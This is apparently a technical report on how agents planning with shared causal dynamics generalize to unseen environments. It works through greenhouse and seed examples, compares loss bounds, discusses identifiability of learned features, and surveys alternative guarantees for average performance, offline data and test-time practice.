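In the shared dynamics, watering raises the chance of wet soil the next day by 0.7, and wet soil raises the chance of a healthy plant the day after that by 0.5. Watering on any of the first three days therefore adds an expected 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 healthy days. The model leaves out the direct effect of watering, but this changes the figure by at most 0.1 in any greenhouse of the family, so the agent is right to water on these days in all of them.

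On day four, watering can no longer help through the soil, because that effect would reach the plant after day five. Only the direct effect on day five remains, and the shared graph has no arrow for it. Both actions therefore have equal value in the agent's model, and the planning oracle may return either. Starting from wet soil and a healthy plant in environment 1, where watering helps directly, the best policy earns 4.25 and one that skips watering on day four earns 4.15. In environment 2, where watering harms the plant, the best policy skips watering on day four and earns 3.95, while one that waters every day earns 3.85. The loss is 0.1 in both cases, the largest for any greenhouse in the family.

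| Bound on the loss from the residual | Greenhouse value |
|---|---|
| Theorem 4.3 of Mutti and colleagues | 400 |
| Simulation lemma | 1.0 |
| Actual worst loss, if the reward is a healthy plant | 0.1 |

Other rewards can lead to a larger loss. Suppose the agent earns 20/27 for each day with a healthy plant and 7/27 for each day on which it does not water. In its model, the benefit of watering on each of the first three days is then 0.35 × 20/27 = 7/27, which equals the reward for not watering, so the two choices are tied. An agent that never waters loses 0.074 on each of these days in environment 1, or 0.22 in total (calculated for this report).

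The loss therefore depends on how many close decisions the agent faces. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (Feng, Yin and Yang, 2019) gives a precise condition for an agent whose model is within a known L1 distance of the true environment. If the best action in every state beats the next best by a large enough margin, the policy that is best in the model is also best in the true environment. The required margin is on the order of the distance times the square of the horizon. In the greenhouses it would have to be about 1.0, so the advantage of 0.35 does not meet the general condition. It is enough here only because we know exactly what the model leaves out.

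The agent also needs fewer draws when the margins are clear. If it knows the graph and the reward is a healthy plant, it only has to learn that watering wets the soil and that wet soil helps the plant. With 20 draws per row, 80 in total, it gets the direction of both effects right with probability above 99.9%. It needs the 32,000 draws for a guarantee that covers every possible reward.

### Is the remaining error unavoidable?

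Mutti and colleagues call the residual's contribution "unavoidable". To test this, we need an example in which every policy loses something, even a policy based on perfect knowledge of the family. The greenhouses provide a small one. On day four the right action depends on the sign of the direct effect, which the agent cannot know. If it tosses a coin, it loses 0.05 in environments 1 and 2, and any other rule loses more in one of them.

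The following example, worked out in this report, shows how large the unavoidable part can get. A gardener has seeds that look alike, and each day puts a seed in the light or in the dark. Once the seed sprouts, it stays sprouted and earns a reward of 1 every day. One variety sprouts overnight with probability λ after a day in the light and never after a day in the dark. A second variety does the opposite. A third sprouts with probability λ/2 after a day in either.

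The third variety's behaviour is the average of all three and serves as the shared dynamics. The other two are at L1 distance λ from it. The shared graph contains only the arrow from today's seed to tomorrow's, because the third variety does not depend on light. The three varieties together are a diverse and even training set, so all four numbered assumptions hold, as do the other conditions of Theorem 4.3.

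Suppose the gardener puts an unsprouted seed in the light on day h with probability q_h. If the seed sprouts that night, it earns a reward on each of the H − h remaining days. When λH is small, the seed has probably not sprouted yet on any given day, so the expected total reward is approximately

- λ · Σ q_h · (H − h) for the variety that needs light,
- λ · Σ (1 − q_h) · (H − h) for the variety that needs darkness.

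With the right placement every day, either variety would earn about λ · Σ (H − h) = λH(H − 1)/2. The losses for the two varieties therefore add up to about λH(H − 1)/2 under any policy, so at least one loss must be about λH(H − 1)/4 or more.

For λ = 0.1 and H = 5, the right placement earns 0.905. A daily coin toss earns 0.476, a loss of 0.43 with either variety. Alternating between light and dark does slightly better on average, because a seed that did not sprout in the light is a little more likely to need darkness. But no policy, with or without memory, can bring its larger loss across the two varieties below 0.42.

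A planner using the shared dynamics may do worse than choosing between light and dark by coin flip. Light and dark have equal value in its model, so the oracle may return "always light". With a seed that needs darkness, this policy earns nothing and loses 0.905, close to the simulation lemma's upper bound of 1.0. For small λH, the upper bound λH(H − 1)/2 is therefore essentially as tight as possible for this method, and even the best zero-shot policy can only reduce the guaranteed loss to half that.

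Mutti and colleagues are right that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, and that it can grow with the residual and with the square of the horizon. But it need not be as large as their published term. For the seeds, that term is 200, more than two hundred times the worst loss of any planner that uses the exact shared dynamics. The term's cubed horizon, number of features and exponential factor in Z all come from the proof.

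### How much further the bound can fall

For larger λH, the simulation lemma itself becomes loose. It assumes that the two models can drift apart by another λ at every step, even after they have already drifted apart completely. Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking how much the two distributions over states still overlap. Two distributions at L1 distance λ share at least 1 − λ/2 of their probability, so after t steps the models still share at least (1 − λ/2)^t. The expected reward at that point can differ only by the part they do not share. Adding up over an episode, they get

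difference in value ≤ H − (2/λ) · [1 − (1 − λ/2)^H].

In the greenhouses, the differences for days one to five are at most 0, 0.05, 0.098, 0.143 and 0.185, compared with 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 in the ordinary lemma. The smaller bounds add up to 0.476, which lowers the bound on the planning loss from 1.0 to 0.951. Over 100 days with the same λ, the ordinary lemma gives a bound of 247 on the difference in value, although the total reward cannot exceed 100. Lobel and Parr's formula gives a bound of 80.

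They also prove that the bound on the difference in value cannot be improved without further assumptions. Their example has one state that earns 1 and another that earns nothing. In the first model, the agent stays in the rewarding state forever. In the second, it leaves that state with probability λ/2 at each step and never returns. The values of the two models differ by exactly the amount in the formula, so the bound is tight for evaluating a given policy. The planning loss is twice the evaluation error only in the worst case, and the seeds come within 5% of that worst case.

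*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from the learner's objective rather than from a finer analysis of the gap between model and reality. For instance, an agent could concentrate on the errors that affect the values of policies it might use. In the greenhouses, an error in the strength of the soil's effect hardly matters, but the sign of watering's direct effect determines what to do on day four. That sign differs between greenhouses, so a single set of shared dynamics cannot include it, however well the agent learns those dynamics.

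A little interaction with the test environment can be enough to remove this part of the loss. If the seed is known to be one of the two choosy varieties, the gardener can put 29 seeds from the same packet in the light for one day. If they need light, at least one will sprout with probability 95%. More generally, Feng and colleagues prove that an agent with an approximate model only has to practise the actions that could still be best given the model's possible error. In the greenhouses, the agent only has to practise the choice on day four. If all actions are tied in the model, as they are for the seeds, the model does not reduce the order of the number of draws needed.

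The agent also has to try the right actions. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator who plans with a simulator of a system that has since changed. Data from the operator's own policy include outcomes only for the actions that policy takes, so recalibrating the simulator with them can miss changes in the outcomes of other actions. For example, an agent that waters every day in environment 2 can notice that something is wrong, because its plants on wet soil are healthy 75% of the time instead of the predicted 80%. But it would have to leave a plant on wet soil unwatered to discover that unwatered plants there are healthy 85% of the time.

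## What the assumptions rule out and how a breach shows

Mutti and colleagues use the laws of motion to motivate their method, but the example fits their theorem poorly. They write that knowing the shared causal structure is often enough for an agent to solve new tasks in unseen environments with few or no interactions. But the theorem also requires the probabilities attached to the shared graph to be nearly equal in every environment, and a change in gravity alters those probabilities without changing any arrow in the graph.

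### The same graph with different strengths

Suppose watering wets the soil with probability 0.9 in half of the greenhouses and 0.5 in the rest, where the water pressure is low. Nothing else differs, so all the greenhouses have the same graph. The best single model uses the midpoint, 0.7. Its L1 distance from either kind of greenhouse is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so λ = 0.4. For H = 5, the total reward is at most 5, and the simulation lemma limits the planning loss to 0.4 × 5 × 4/2 = 4, while the corresponding term in Theorem 4.3 is 1,600.

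The actual loss depends on the reward. An agent rewarded only for healthy plants loses nothing, because watering is right at either pressure. If the reward also subtracts the value of 0.2 healthy days for each watering, the agent can lose. In the model, watering on one of the first three days adds (0.7 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.25 healthy days, which is more than the penalty, so the agent waters. At low pressure the true gain is only 0.15, so the agent loses the value of 0.05 healthy days on each of the three days.

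Gravity is a harder case. A ball dropped from 10 metres is at 5.1 metres after one second on Earth and at 9.2 metres on the Moon. If the agent's features give the height to the nearest metre, the two next states differ, so their distributions are at L1 distance 2. Any shared model is then at distance 1 or more from at least one of them, and the bound exceeds the maximum reward. The guarantee is therefore uninformative for a family of environments much like the one that motivates it.

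The natural remedy is to make gravity a feature. The law of motion is then a single conditional distribution, and gravity no longer adds to the residual. But the agent must know the local gravity on arrival, and a probability table has separate rows for each value of gravity, so practice at Earth's gravity fills no row for the Moon's. A smooth function can carry over from one value to another. *Semigroup-JEPA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network to predict motion from video, with the strength of gravity as an input. For a ball in flight, the training values were around 9.8 and the test values covered a much wider range. The network predicted positions better than two comparison models at 22 of 25 test values, and the exceptions were all at very weak gravity.

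An agent that isn't told what has changed has to infer it from experience. In *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), a model's accuracy on unseen pairs of mechanisms rose from 31.6% to 69.3% when it received 256 recorded transitions. A zero-shot agent would not have these transitions.

### A wider family has a larger residual

Adding an environment to a family cannot lower the smallest achievable residual. The new environment may remove arrows from the shared graph but cannot add any, so it cannot widen the choice of models, and the chosen model must also be close to the new environment.

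Adding a single greenhouse with a broken tap to the original family greatly weakens the guarantee. In that greenhouse, the soil is wet tomorrow with probability 0.2 whether or not the agent waters. Its graph has no arrow from watering to soil, so the shared graph loses that arrow too. The shared dynamics must then give one probability of wet soil for both watered and unwatered days. The best choice is 0.55, halfway between 0.9 and 0.2, and the residual rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The bound on the planning loss rises from 1 to 7, which is more than the most reward the agent could earn.

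Intersecting the graphs can also discard information needed for planning. In the agent's model watering no longer has any effect, so the planning oracle may return "never water", which loses 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 healthy days in a greenhouse with a working tap and no direct effect of watering. A model that kept the arrow, with probabilities of 0.55 after watering and 0.2 otherwise, would have the same residual of 0.7, but an agent using it would water, which is right where the tap works and harmless where it is broken.

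A training set with both working and broken taps also cannot be even. Averaged over such a set, watering still makes wet soil more likely, and shared dynamics with no arrow from watering to wet soil cannot reproduce that effect.

Whoever defines the family has to balance including more environments against keeping the residual small. One option is to inspect each greenhouse first and exclude those with broken taps. Another is to split the greenhouses into two families, one with normal water pressure and one with low. Each family then has a residual of zero, provided that someone reads the pressure gauge before the agent starts.

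Training data can show that a family is too wide. If the L1 distance between two training environments is D for some state and action, then λ is at least D/2 for any shared model. For example, in 1,000 watered draws from a greenhouse at each pressure, the soil is wet about 900 times in one greenhouse and 500 times in the other, so D is about 0.8 and λ is at least about 0.4.

The other assumptions exclude different things, and their breaches leave different traces.

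| Assumption | What it excludes | How a breach shows | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small residual | Equal graphs with unequal strengths | Training environments differ at the same state and action | Add the varying quantity as a feature; split the family |
| Diversity | Training sets with a local effect in common | A held-out environment lacks a "shared" arrow | Train in that environment too |
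| Evenness | Lopsided training sets | Estimates shift when one environment is left out | Rebalance the set |
| Sparsity | Features with many parents | More data keep adding arrows | Assume that effects add up |
| No hidden variables | Unrecorded causes | Older history improves the forecast | More sensors; memory |
| Known, discrete features | Pixels and continuous quantities | The graph changes with the encoder or the bin width | Anchor features to measurements; use equations |
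| No effects within a step | Fast reactions | Next-state features are correlated after fixing state and action | Shorter steps; merged features |
| No cancelling dependencies | Exclusive-or effects | A pair is dependent only with other features fixed | Conditional tests |
| Same states and actions | New objects and tools | An action has no entry in the model | Describe objects by type |
| Fixed dynamics | Wear, growth, seasons | Errors grow with time | Add age as a feature; use recent data |

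### Hidden variables

A sampler lets the agent set every feature it knows about, but no others. Suppose half of all seedlings have root rot, which lasts the whole episode and is not among the features. On wet soil, a seedling with sound roots is healthy the next day with probability 0.95, and one with rotten roots with probability 0.65. Each draw from the sampler uses a new seedling, so the agent estimates the probability as 0.80, which is the correct average.

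During an episode, though, the agent has the same plant every day. After a healthy day on wet soil, sound roots are more likely, and the chance of another healthy day on wet soil is 0.83. After an unhealthy day it is only 0.69. The agent's model gives 0.80 in both cases. No number of independent draws can reveal this mistake, because each one starts with a new seedling. Detecting it requires trajectories, which can show whether yesterday's observations improve the forecast once today's state and action are known. If they do, the state is missing something. Adding yesterday's health as a feature recovers part of the missing information, and examining the roots would recover all of it.

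A further problem with records that someone else produced is that a hidden variable may have influenced the actions, as age did in the clinic. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) treat a forecast as the effect of an action only if there are examples of every action and no such variable exists.

A small experiment that assigned treatments by coin toss would have exposed the clinic's mistake, but more records of the same kind would not. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an agent that combines the two sources by first learning what it can from confounded records and then refining its estimates by experiment.

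### Features learned from pixels

A camera delivers pixels, so the agent would have to work out that soil and leaves are useful features. *CausalWAM* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, the data do not determine such features, even if the learner also sees the actions. Two models can produce exactly the same images and actions while their hidden variables differ by an arbitrary invertible transformation.

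Several results from 2026 narrow this down by adding assumptions. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study a method that trains an encoder, a network that turns each image into a short list of numbers called a code. The training pulls the codes of consecutive images together while keeping the codes as a whole in a standard Gaussian distribution. Suppose the true variables are independent Gaussians, each with a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next. A code that is linear in the true variables keeps this correlation, while a quadratic code has a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73. Pulling consecutive codes together therefore favours the linear code, and the Gaussian condition makes it a rotation of the true variables, possibly with a reflection. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables, additive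 noise and a distribution that stays constant over time, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan et al., 2026) extends the result to agents that act. It assumes that each image determines the full state and that the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise. The learner then recovers the state and its response to actions, up to a common rotation, if each true variable is more predictable than any nonlinear combination of the true variables and if the actions still vary once the state is known. A gardener who waters exactly when the soil is dry violates the second condition. If the actions vary only a little, a model with a small training error can still be badly wrong about actions that are rare in the data.

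A rotation does no harm to a planner that uses the whole state. Klindt and colleagues prove that it finds the same plan at the same cost, as long as the costs themselves do not change under rotation. It does harm a sparse graph. Take two variables that each depend only on their own past:

x′ = 0.6x + noise and y′ = 0.4y + noise.

Suppose the learner instead finds u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2, which is a rotation by 45 degrees, with one reflection. Substituting gives

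u′ = 0.5u + 0.1v + noise and v′ = 0.1u + 0.5v + noise.

Each feature now has two parents instead of one. With 20 variables, each learned feature would generally have 20 parents. If the agent trains a separate encoder in each environment, the rotations may also differ, and intersecting the graphs would then compare features that do not correspond. An easy check is to train the encoder twice from different random starting points. If the two graphs differ, the data do not determine the features.

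Removing the rotation takes further information. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, use information about which observed quantities each variable affects. Suppose one variable changes only the pixels of the soil and another only those of the leaves. Any mixture of the two changes both sets of pixels, so the correct rotation must be the one in which the variables have the fewest effects on the pixels. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers every variable up to order and sign if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities and no effects cancel out. Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, use true states from a simulator to fix the learned variables during training. They prove that their method identifies the correct graph, given unlimited data and perfect optimization. But an agent with access to the true states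 has less need to learn features from pixels.

Some variables are not visible in an image. *Identifiability Without Gaussianity* (2026) lists mass, charge and internal temperature as examples, and proves that a model given only the image must make the same prediction for any two states that look the same. A sequence of images can sometimes help, because a heavy object accelerates more slowly than a light one under the same push.

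### Continuous quantities

Even perfectly recovered variables may be continuous, while Mutti and colleagues require discrete features. Continuous values can be sorted into bins, but the residual then depends on the bin width.

Suppose soil moisture falls by exactly 10 points a day in one greenhouse and 12 in another. With bins one point wide, the two greenhouses never move from the same state to the same next state, so their L1 distance is 2. With bins 10 points wide, and readings spread evenly within each bin, the first greenhouse always moves down one bin. The second moves down one bin 80% of the time and two bins otherwise, so the distance is only 0.4. The L1 distance ignores how far apart states are, so with narrow bins an error of two points counts as much as one of fifty.

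Wide bins turn the exact reading into a hidden variable. Readings of 51 and 59 are in the same bin, but in the second greenhouse they fall to 39 and 47, which are in different bins. Narrow bins avoid this but need far more data. For a feature with two parents, the number of draws grows with the cube of the number of bins, so going from 10 bins to 100 multiplies the number of draws by 1,000.

In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Dynamical Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, Maran, Tedeschi and colleagues model the environment with equations instead of tables. They assume that the next state is a function of the current state and action, plus noise. The function is a sum of a few terms from a large library of candidates, so "sparse" refers to the number of terms, not the number of parents. They give the first bounds for such nonlinear systems on the reward that an agent loses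 while learning, and these bounds grow with the number of terms present. The result allows many kinds of noise and a model that is only approximately right. However, the algorithm with the guarantee takes too much computation to be practical, so they use a simpler variant in their experiments. Their agent also learns in the environment where it collects its rewards, so the bounds do not cover a plan for an environment that it has never visited.

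### Fast reactions and crowded graphs

The agent can use the draws it already has to check for effects within a time step. In the earlier example of a plant that responds to the soil within a day, the soil is wet after 20% of unwatered days and the plant is healthy after 40%. If the two were independent, both would be true after 8% of unwatered days, but both are true after 16%. Besides shortening the time step, one remedy is to merge soil and plant into a single feature with four values. The model can then represent any relation between them, but it needs a larger table.

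Sparsity fails in a less obvious way when a feature has many weak parents. Suppose 20 two-valued features each raise or lower the chance of a healthy plant by 0.01. Each has a strength of 0.02, so a test with a threshold of 0.05 may miss all of them. When all 20 act in the same direction, they change the chance by 0.2, an L1 distance of 0.4, which is as bad as the two water pressures. With a lower threshold and enough draws, the test would find the arrows one after another, but a full table for 20 parents has 1,048,576 rows.

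If the parents' effects add up, 21 numbers are enough, one for the baseline and one for each parent. An additive model cannot represent an exclusive-or, so its predictions are worth checking on combinations of features that the agent did not use for the fit.

### New objects, new actions and drift

The method assumes that all environments in the family have the same features and actions. If a new greenhouse has a heater, the agent's model has no entry for turning it on, which is easy to notice. A new object outside the list of features is harder to notice. For example, a second plant that draws water from the same soil changes the soil's dynamics, but the agent detects this only as an unexplained increase in the residual.

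One remedy is to learn the dynamics for each type of object and reuse them for every copy. Kori and Russo's definition of a causal world model allows this, since it lets the set of objects change from one step to the next. Changing the robot's body is a bigger step. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) tested prediction but not planning. It reports that a model trained on recordings of three types of robot predicted the motion of two other types, without adaptation, more stably than comparison models did.

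The dynamics must also stay fixed during an episode. Suppose a tap clogs, so that watering wets the soil with probability 0.9 on day one, 0.8 on day two and so on down to 0.5 on day five. An agent that assumes 0.9 throughout has an L1 error of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on the five days. Using the largest of these as λ gives a bound of 8. The simulation lemma also works with a separate error for each day, weighted by the number of days that remain:

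0 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.

Late drift does less harm than early drift. Sorting the prediction errors by date reveals drift. If all taps clog at the same rate, the model can use a tap's age as a feature.

When the drift is irregular, the agent has to estimate the current dynamics from recent experience. *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (2026) tests this with a robot arm whose load grows from 0.1 to 4 kg while it moves. The model does not receive the mass as an input. When the load passed from the training range to the unseen range of 2 to 4 kg, the model's position error grew by 1.8 cm, compared with 12.7 to 18.8 cm for three other methods. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) includes a test of sudden failure in which one motor stops working mid-episode, a change that no adjustment of mass or damping can represent.

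### What a finite test can certify

Mutti and colleagues offer no way to check λ from samples, and no such check can exist for an unrestricted family, because the residual is a maximum over the whole family and a single untested member can determine it. Suppose someone tests 1,000 greenhouses and finds each within 0.1 of the agent's model. The measurements would be the same if the family also included an untested greenhouse with a broken tap.

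A finite test can support a weaker statement about most of the family. Suppose 59 environments, drawn at random and not used for training, are each compared with the finished model. If the model's error exceeds the chosen tolerance in more than 5% of the family, the probability that all 59 pass is below 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485. So if all 59 pass, one can state with 95% confidence that the error exceeds the tolerance in at most 5% of the family. For a share q instead of 5%, the test needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q) environments.

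| Largest share that may exceed the tolerance | Environments that must all pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Someone who wants to allow one failure at the 5% level needs 93 environments instead of 59, and has to decide this beforehand.

The statement concerns the finished model, however the agent arrived at it, so it does not depend on diversity, evenness or a correct graph. If the tolerance is an L1 distance of 0.1 at every state and action, the simulation lemma implies that the planning loss over five days is at most 1 in at least 95% of greenhouses, for any reward.

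The test environments must be drawn at random from the same population as the environments where the agent will work. Testing in 59 greenhouses from one dry region gives little evidence about how the agent will perform in a wet region. A random sample can also miss rare failures. If 1% of greenhouses have a broken tap, there is a 55% chance that a sample of 59 includes none of them.

Checking every state and action is easy in a greenhouse with eight combinations, but 24 two-valued features give about 17 million. A faster test is to run the agent's policy in each environment and compare the reward with the model's prediction. A good match confirms the prediction only for that policy and that reward, and does not prove that the policy is close to optimal.

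### Finding the errors behind a failure

When a plan fails, the model has usually made many wrong predictions, most of them harmless. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the ones that caused the failure. The method needs one recorded episode from the real environment, the agent's policy, and a model that can restart from any state in the recording.

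1. The method selects some of the recorded steps and replays the episode. At a selected step, the model generates the transition. At the others, the replay keeps the recorded transition for as long as it follows the recorded path. Once it leaves that path, the model generates everything that follows.
2. The difference between the recorded return (the total reward) and the replayed one measures how much the selected steps matter together.
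3. Repeating this for many selections gives each step a Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a total fairly among its contributors.

Suppose replacing step A alone regains 1 point, replacing step B alone regains nothing, and replacing both regains 3. If A comes first, it contributes 1 and B adds 2. If B comes first, it contributes 0 and A adds 3. Averaging over the two orders gives A a share of 2 and B a share of 1, which add up to the 3 points.

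An episode of 1,860 steps has 2¹⁸⁶⁰ possible selections, far too many to try. Li and colleagues instead treat each half of the episode as a single step and compute its share. They discard any block whose share is practically zero, halve the remaining blocks and repeat. After 11 rounds, each block is a single step. The amount of computation grows with the logarithm of the episode's length, but exponentially with the number of steps that matter.

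The main example is the video game Pong. An agent that wins with the full 21 points in the normal game scored only 15 when the screen went black at 15 moments. The method traced the whole drop in score to two of these blackouts, at steps 536 and 1311. The first blackout led to a lost point only at step 600, so looking just before the lost point would have missed it. The method needed 156 replays, while a version without the repeated halving found neither cause in 5,000 replays.

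In this test Li and colleagues inserted the blackouts themselves and used the unmodified game as the agent's model. They also tried two learned models, where nobody knows the true causes. They ranked the steps by their shares and put real transitions back into the model's predicted episode until it matched the real outcome. In Pong this took 2.7 transitions on average, compared with 6.0 when they ranked steps by the error in the predicted image. In a task where a robot moves a cube, the advantage was smaller, at 5.2 blocks of steps compared with 6.4.

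The proof that the method finds every cause assumes that only a few steps matter and that their errors all push the return in the same direction. The method also assumes that no hidden variables confound the outcome. In an environment as random as a greenhouse, a wrong model is also hard to tell from bad luck. If the agent waters, the soil stays dry and the plant wilts, the method attributes the wilting to that step, but even a working tap leaves the soil dry one time in ten. Several failures together are more informative, since the soil stays dry on three watered days in a row with probability 0.001 if the tap works and 0.51 if it is broken.

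## Guarantees available when the shared-dynamics assumption fails

When the residual is large, Mutti and colleagues' bound exceeds the most reward the agent could earn. Other theorems still apply, but each requires something else, such as a narrower family of environments, a weaker goal, practice in the test environment or knowledge of what differs there.

### If only the observations differ

The L1 distance counts every difference between environments, including those that don't matter for the task. Suppose each greenhouse has a sticky trap, which catches a fly on 90% of days in some greenhouses and on 10% in others. The flies affect neither the soil nor the plant, and watering has no direct effect on the plant. If the features exclude the trap, the residual is zero. If they include it, the two kinds of greenhouse are at L1 distance 1.6, so the residual is at least 0.8. The simulation lemma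 then gives a bound of 8 on the planning loss over five days, although the total reward is at most 5.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) studies families of this kind. In a block decision process, a hidden state determines the reward and the next hidden state in the same way in every environment, but each environment turns the hidden state into observations differently. Each observation can come from only one hidden state, so the agent can in principle work out the state from what it sees.

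The agent chooses which features to keep using invariant causal prediction, a statistical method that looks for features whose relation to a target variable stays the same in all training environments.

1. The agent starts with the reward as its only target.
2. It finds the direct causes of the target among the current features and keeps them.
3. It treats each of these causes as a new target and repeats the search.
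4. It stops when the search turns up nothing new.

The agent has to keep all the ancestors of the reward, meaning its causes, their causes and so on. In a greenhouse, the reward depends only on the plant's health. An agent that kept only this feature could not tell wet soil from dry, so it could not learn that watering helps. The search therefore continues from the plant to the soil, and leaves out the trap. Zhang and colleagues give the example of CartPole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward, but predicting future rewards also requires their velocities. Zhang and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that the ancestors together form a description of the state whose rewards and transitions are the same in every environment.

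If the agent learns this description only approximately, Theorem 3 limits the error in a policy's value:

error in value ≤ (J_R + γ · L · J_D) / (1 − γ).

Here J_R is the largest error in the predicted reward and J_D is the largest error in the predicted transitions. J_D is measured as a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. L limits how quickly the policy's value changes between nearby states, and γ is the discount factor. With J_R = 0, J_D = 0.01, L = 2 and γ = 0.8 (a horizon of about five steps), the error is at most 0.08.

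The maxima are taken over all observations, so the bound is small only if the learned description also works for observations from the test environment. To address this, Theorem 2 bounds the transition model's average error in a new environment by its error in the old one plus a term for how differently the agent's states are distributed in the two. Zhang and colleagues concede that the theorem's conditions are hard to guarantee in practice.

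The method also assumes that no environment changes how the reward's ancestors behave, which excludes the original greenhouses, where the direct effect of watering on the plant varies. The version with the strongest guarantee assumes linear relations, and the number of subsets it must search grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching about a million per target for 20 features. If a feature never varies in training, the agent may keep it by mistake, much as a training set without diversity leaves too many arrows in the causal model. The features are also chosen for one reward, so an agent rewarded for catching flies would need a different set that includes the trap.

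### If average performance is enough

If two flower pots look the same but need opposite treatment, no zero-shot policy can be close to optimal in both. A policy can still come close to the best average performance across pots that any single policy can achieve. Ye and colleagues present an algorithm for this, OMERM (optimistic model-based empirical risk minimization).

1. The agent draws N environments at random.
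2. In each one, it estimates the transitions and rewards by counting, and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, so that its estimates of value err on the high side.
3. It picks the policy with the highest average estimate over the N environments, runs it for one episode in each and updates the counts.
4. After K rounds, it returns one of the K policies at random.

With the total reward scaled to at most 1, the result is within ε of the best average with probability at least 2/3 if N is on the order of log(size of the policy class)/ε². K must be on the order of H²S²A/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Repeating the procedure raises the probability. The theorem holds however much the environments differ.

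A greenhouse has four states, five days and two actions, so there are 2²⁰ deterministic policies. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,500 random greenhouses are enough to find a policy within half a healthy day of the best average with probability 95%, if the agent knows each policy's exact value in each greenhouse. If the user considers only the 32 fixed watering schedules, about 1,400 are enough. Mutti and colleagues need only three greenhouses, but they must be diverse and even.

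The weaker goal can lead to a better plan. Suppose 1% of greenhouses have a broken tap, which is enough to make a planner that uses the shared dynamics indifferent to watering. A policy chosen for its average value still waters the plants, because watering helps in 99% of greenhouses and does no harm in the rest. But if most pots had a drainage hole, the same method would water every pot and drown the plants in sealed ones. For tasks where a large loss is unacceptable, Ye and colleagues recommend finding a training environment close to the target rather than training in a diverse set and hoping that the policy generalizes.

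### If there are only records

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, pursue the same average goal with recorded data. They first show that each record needs a label identifying its environment, because without labels the pooled records look exactly like records from a single average environment. This average weights each environment in proportion to how often its records contain the action in question.

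Suppose treatment A keeps plants healthy with probability 0.8 in sunny greenhouses and 0.2 in dark ones, while treatment B does so with probability 0.9 and 0.3. Gardeners use A 90% of the time in sunny greenhouses and 10% of the time in dark ones, and B otherwise. If half the records come from each kind of greenhouse, the pooled success rate is 0.74 for A and 0.36 for B, so an agent without greenhouse labels picks A even though B is better in both kinds.

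Wang and colleagues give a harsher example with two equally common environments, a single state and three actions. If the environments are greenhouses and the actions are plant treatments, A gives a reward of 1 in the first greenhouse and −1 in the second, B gives 0 and 1, and C gives −1 and 1. The first gardener nearly always uses A and occasionally B, while the second always uses C. In the pooled records, A and C therefore always give 1 and B always gives 0. The agent chooses A or C, each of which averages 0 across the two greenhouses, when B would average 0.5.

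Labels alone would not help the agent here, because no record shows what B does in the second greenhouse. The bounds of Wang and colleagues therefore have two parts, one for having too few environments and one for gaps in the records.

Their algorithm PERM (pessimistic empirical risk minimization) evaluates every candidate policy in each recorded environment, subtracts an allowance Γ for uncertainty, and returns the policy with the highest average. With probability at least 1 − δ, it falls short of the best average by at most

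7 · √(2 · log(6N/δ)/n) + (2/n) · Σ Γ,

where n is the number of environments and N measures the size of the policy class. The sum adds up, over all environments and steps, the average allowance along the path of the policy with the best average value. A bad policy that nobody recorded therefore doesn't increase the bound. The first part has no factor for the horizon, so it presumably refers to total rewards scaled to at most 1.

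PERM has to keep a model or value estimate for every environment. PPPO (pessimistic proximal policy optimization) avoids this by going through the environments one at a time. After each one, it shifts the policy's probabilities towards actions with a high pessimistic value, and at the end it returns one of the n policies at random. The first part of its bound is 10 · √(H² · log A/n), where A is the number of actions, so this part doesn't depend on the size of the policy class. However, the theorem guarantees the bound only with probability 2/3.

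The constants in both bounds are large. For the first part of PPPO's bound to guarantee an error of at most half a healthy day, the stated condition requires about 28,000 greenhouses. PERM's condition requires about 730,000 with the 2²⁰ deterministic policies and δ = 0.05. These numbers are sufficient, but the Hoeffding figure of 3,500 suggests that far fewer greenhouses would probably be enough. Wang and colleagues note that the first part of PERM's bound shrinks if a policy's value varies little between environments.

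### If the agent may practise in the test environment

An agent that can repeat the task in the test environment can aim for the best policy there, not just the one that does best on average. The relevant measure is then regret, the planning loss summed over K episodes. For this case, Ye and colleagues propose policy collection-elimination, which prepares a short list of policies during training.

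Before the test, the agent draws random environments, computes a near-optimal policy for each and tries it in all the others. It then looks for a small set of policies, each with a predicted value, that includes a good policy with a roughly correct prediction for almost every environment. If the set is too large for the number of environments drawn, the agent doubles that number and starts again. In the test environment, the agent runs the policy with the highest predicted value. If the average reward differs from the prediction by more than chance can explain, it discards that policy and runs the one with the next highest predicted value.

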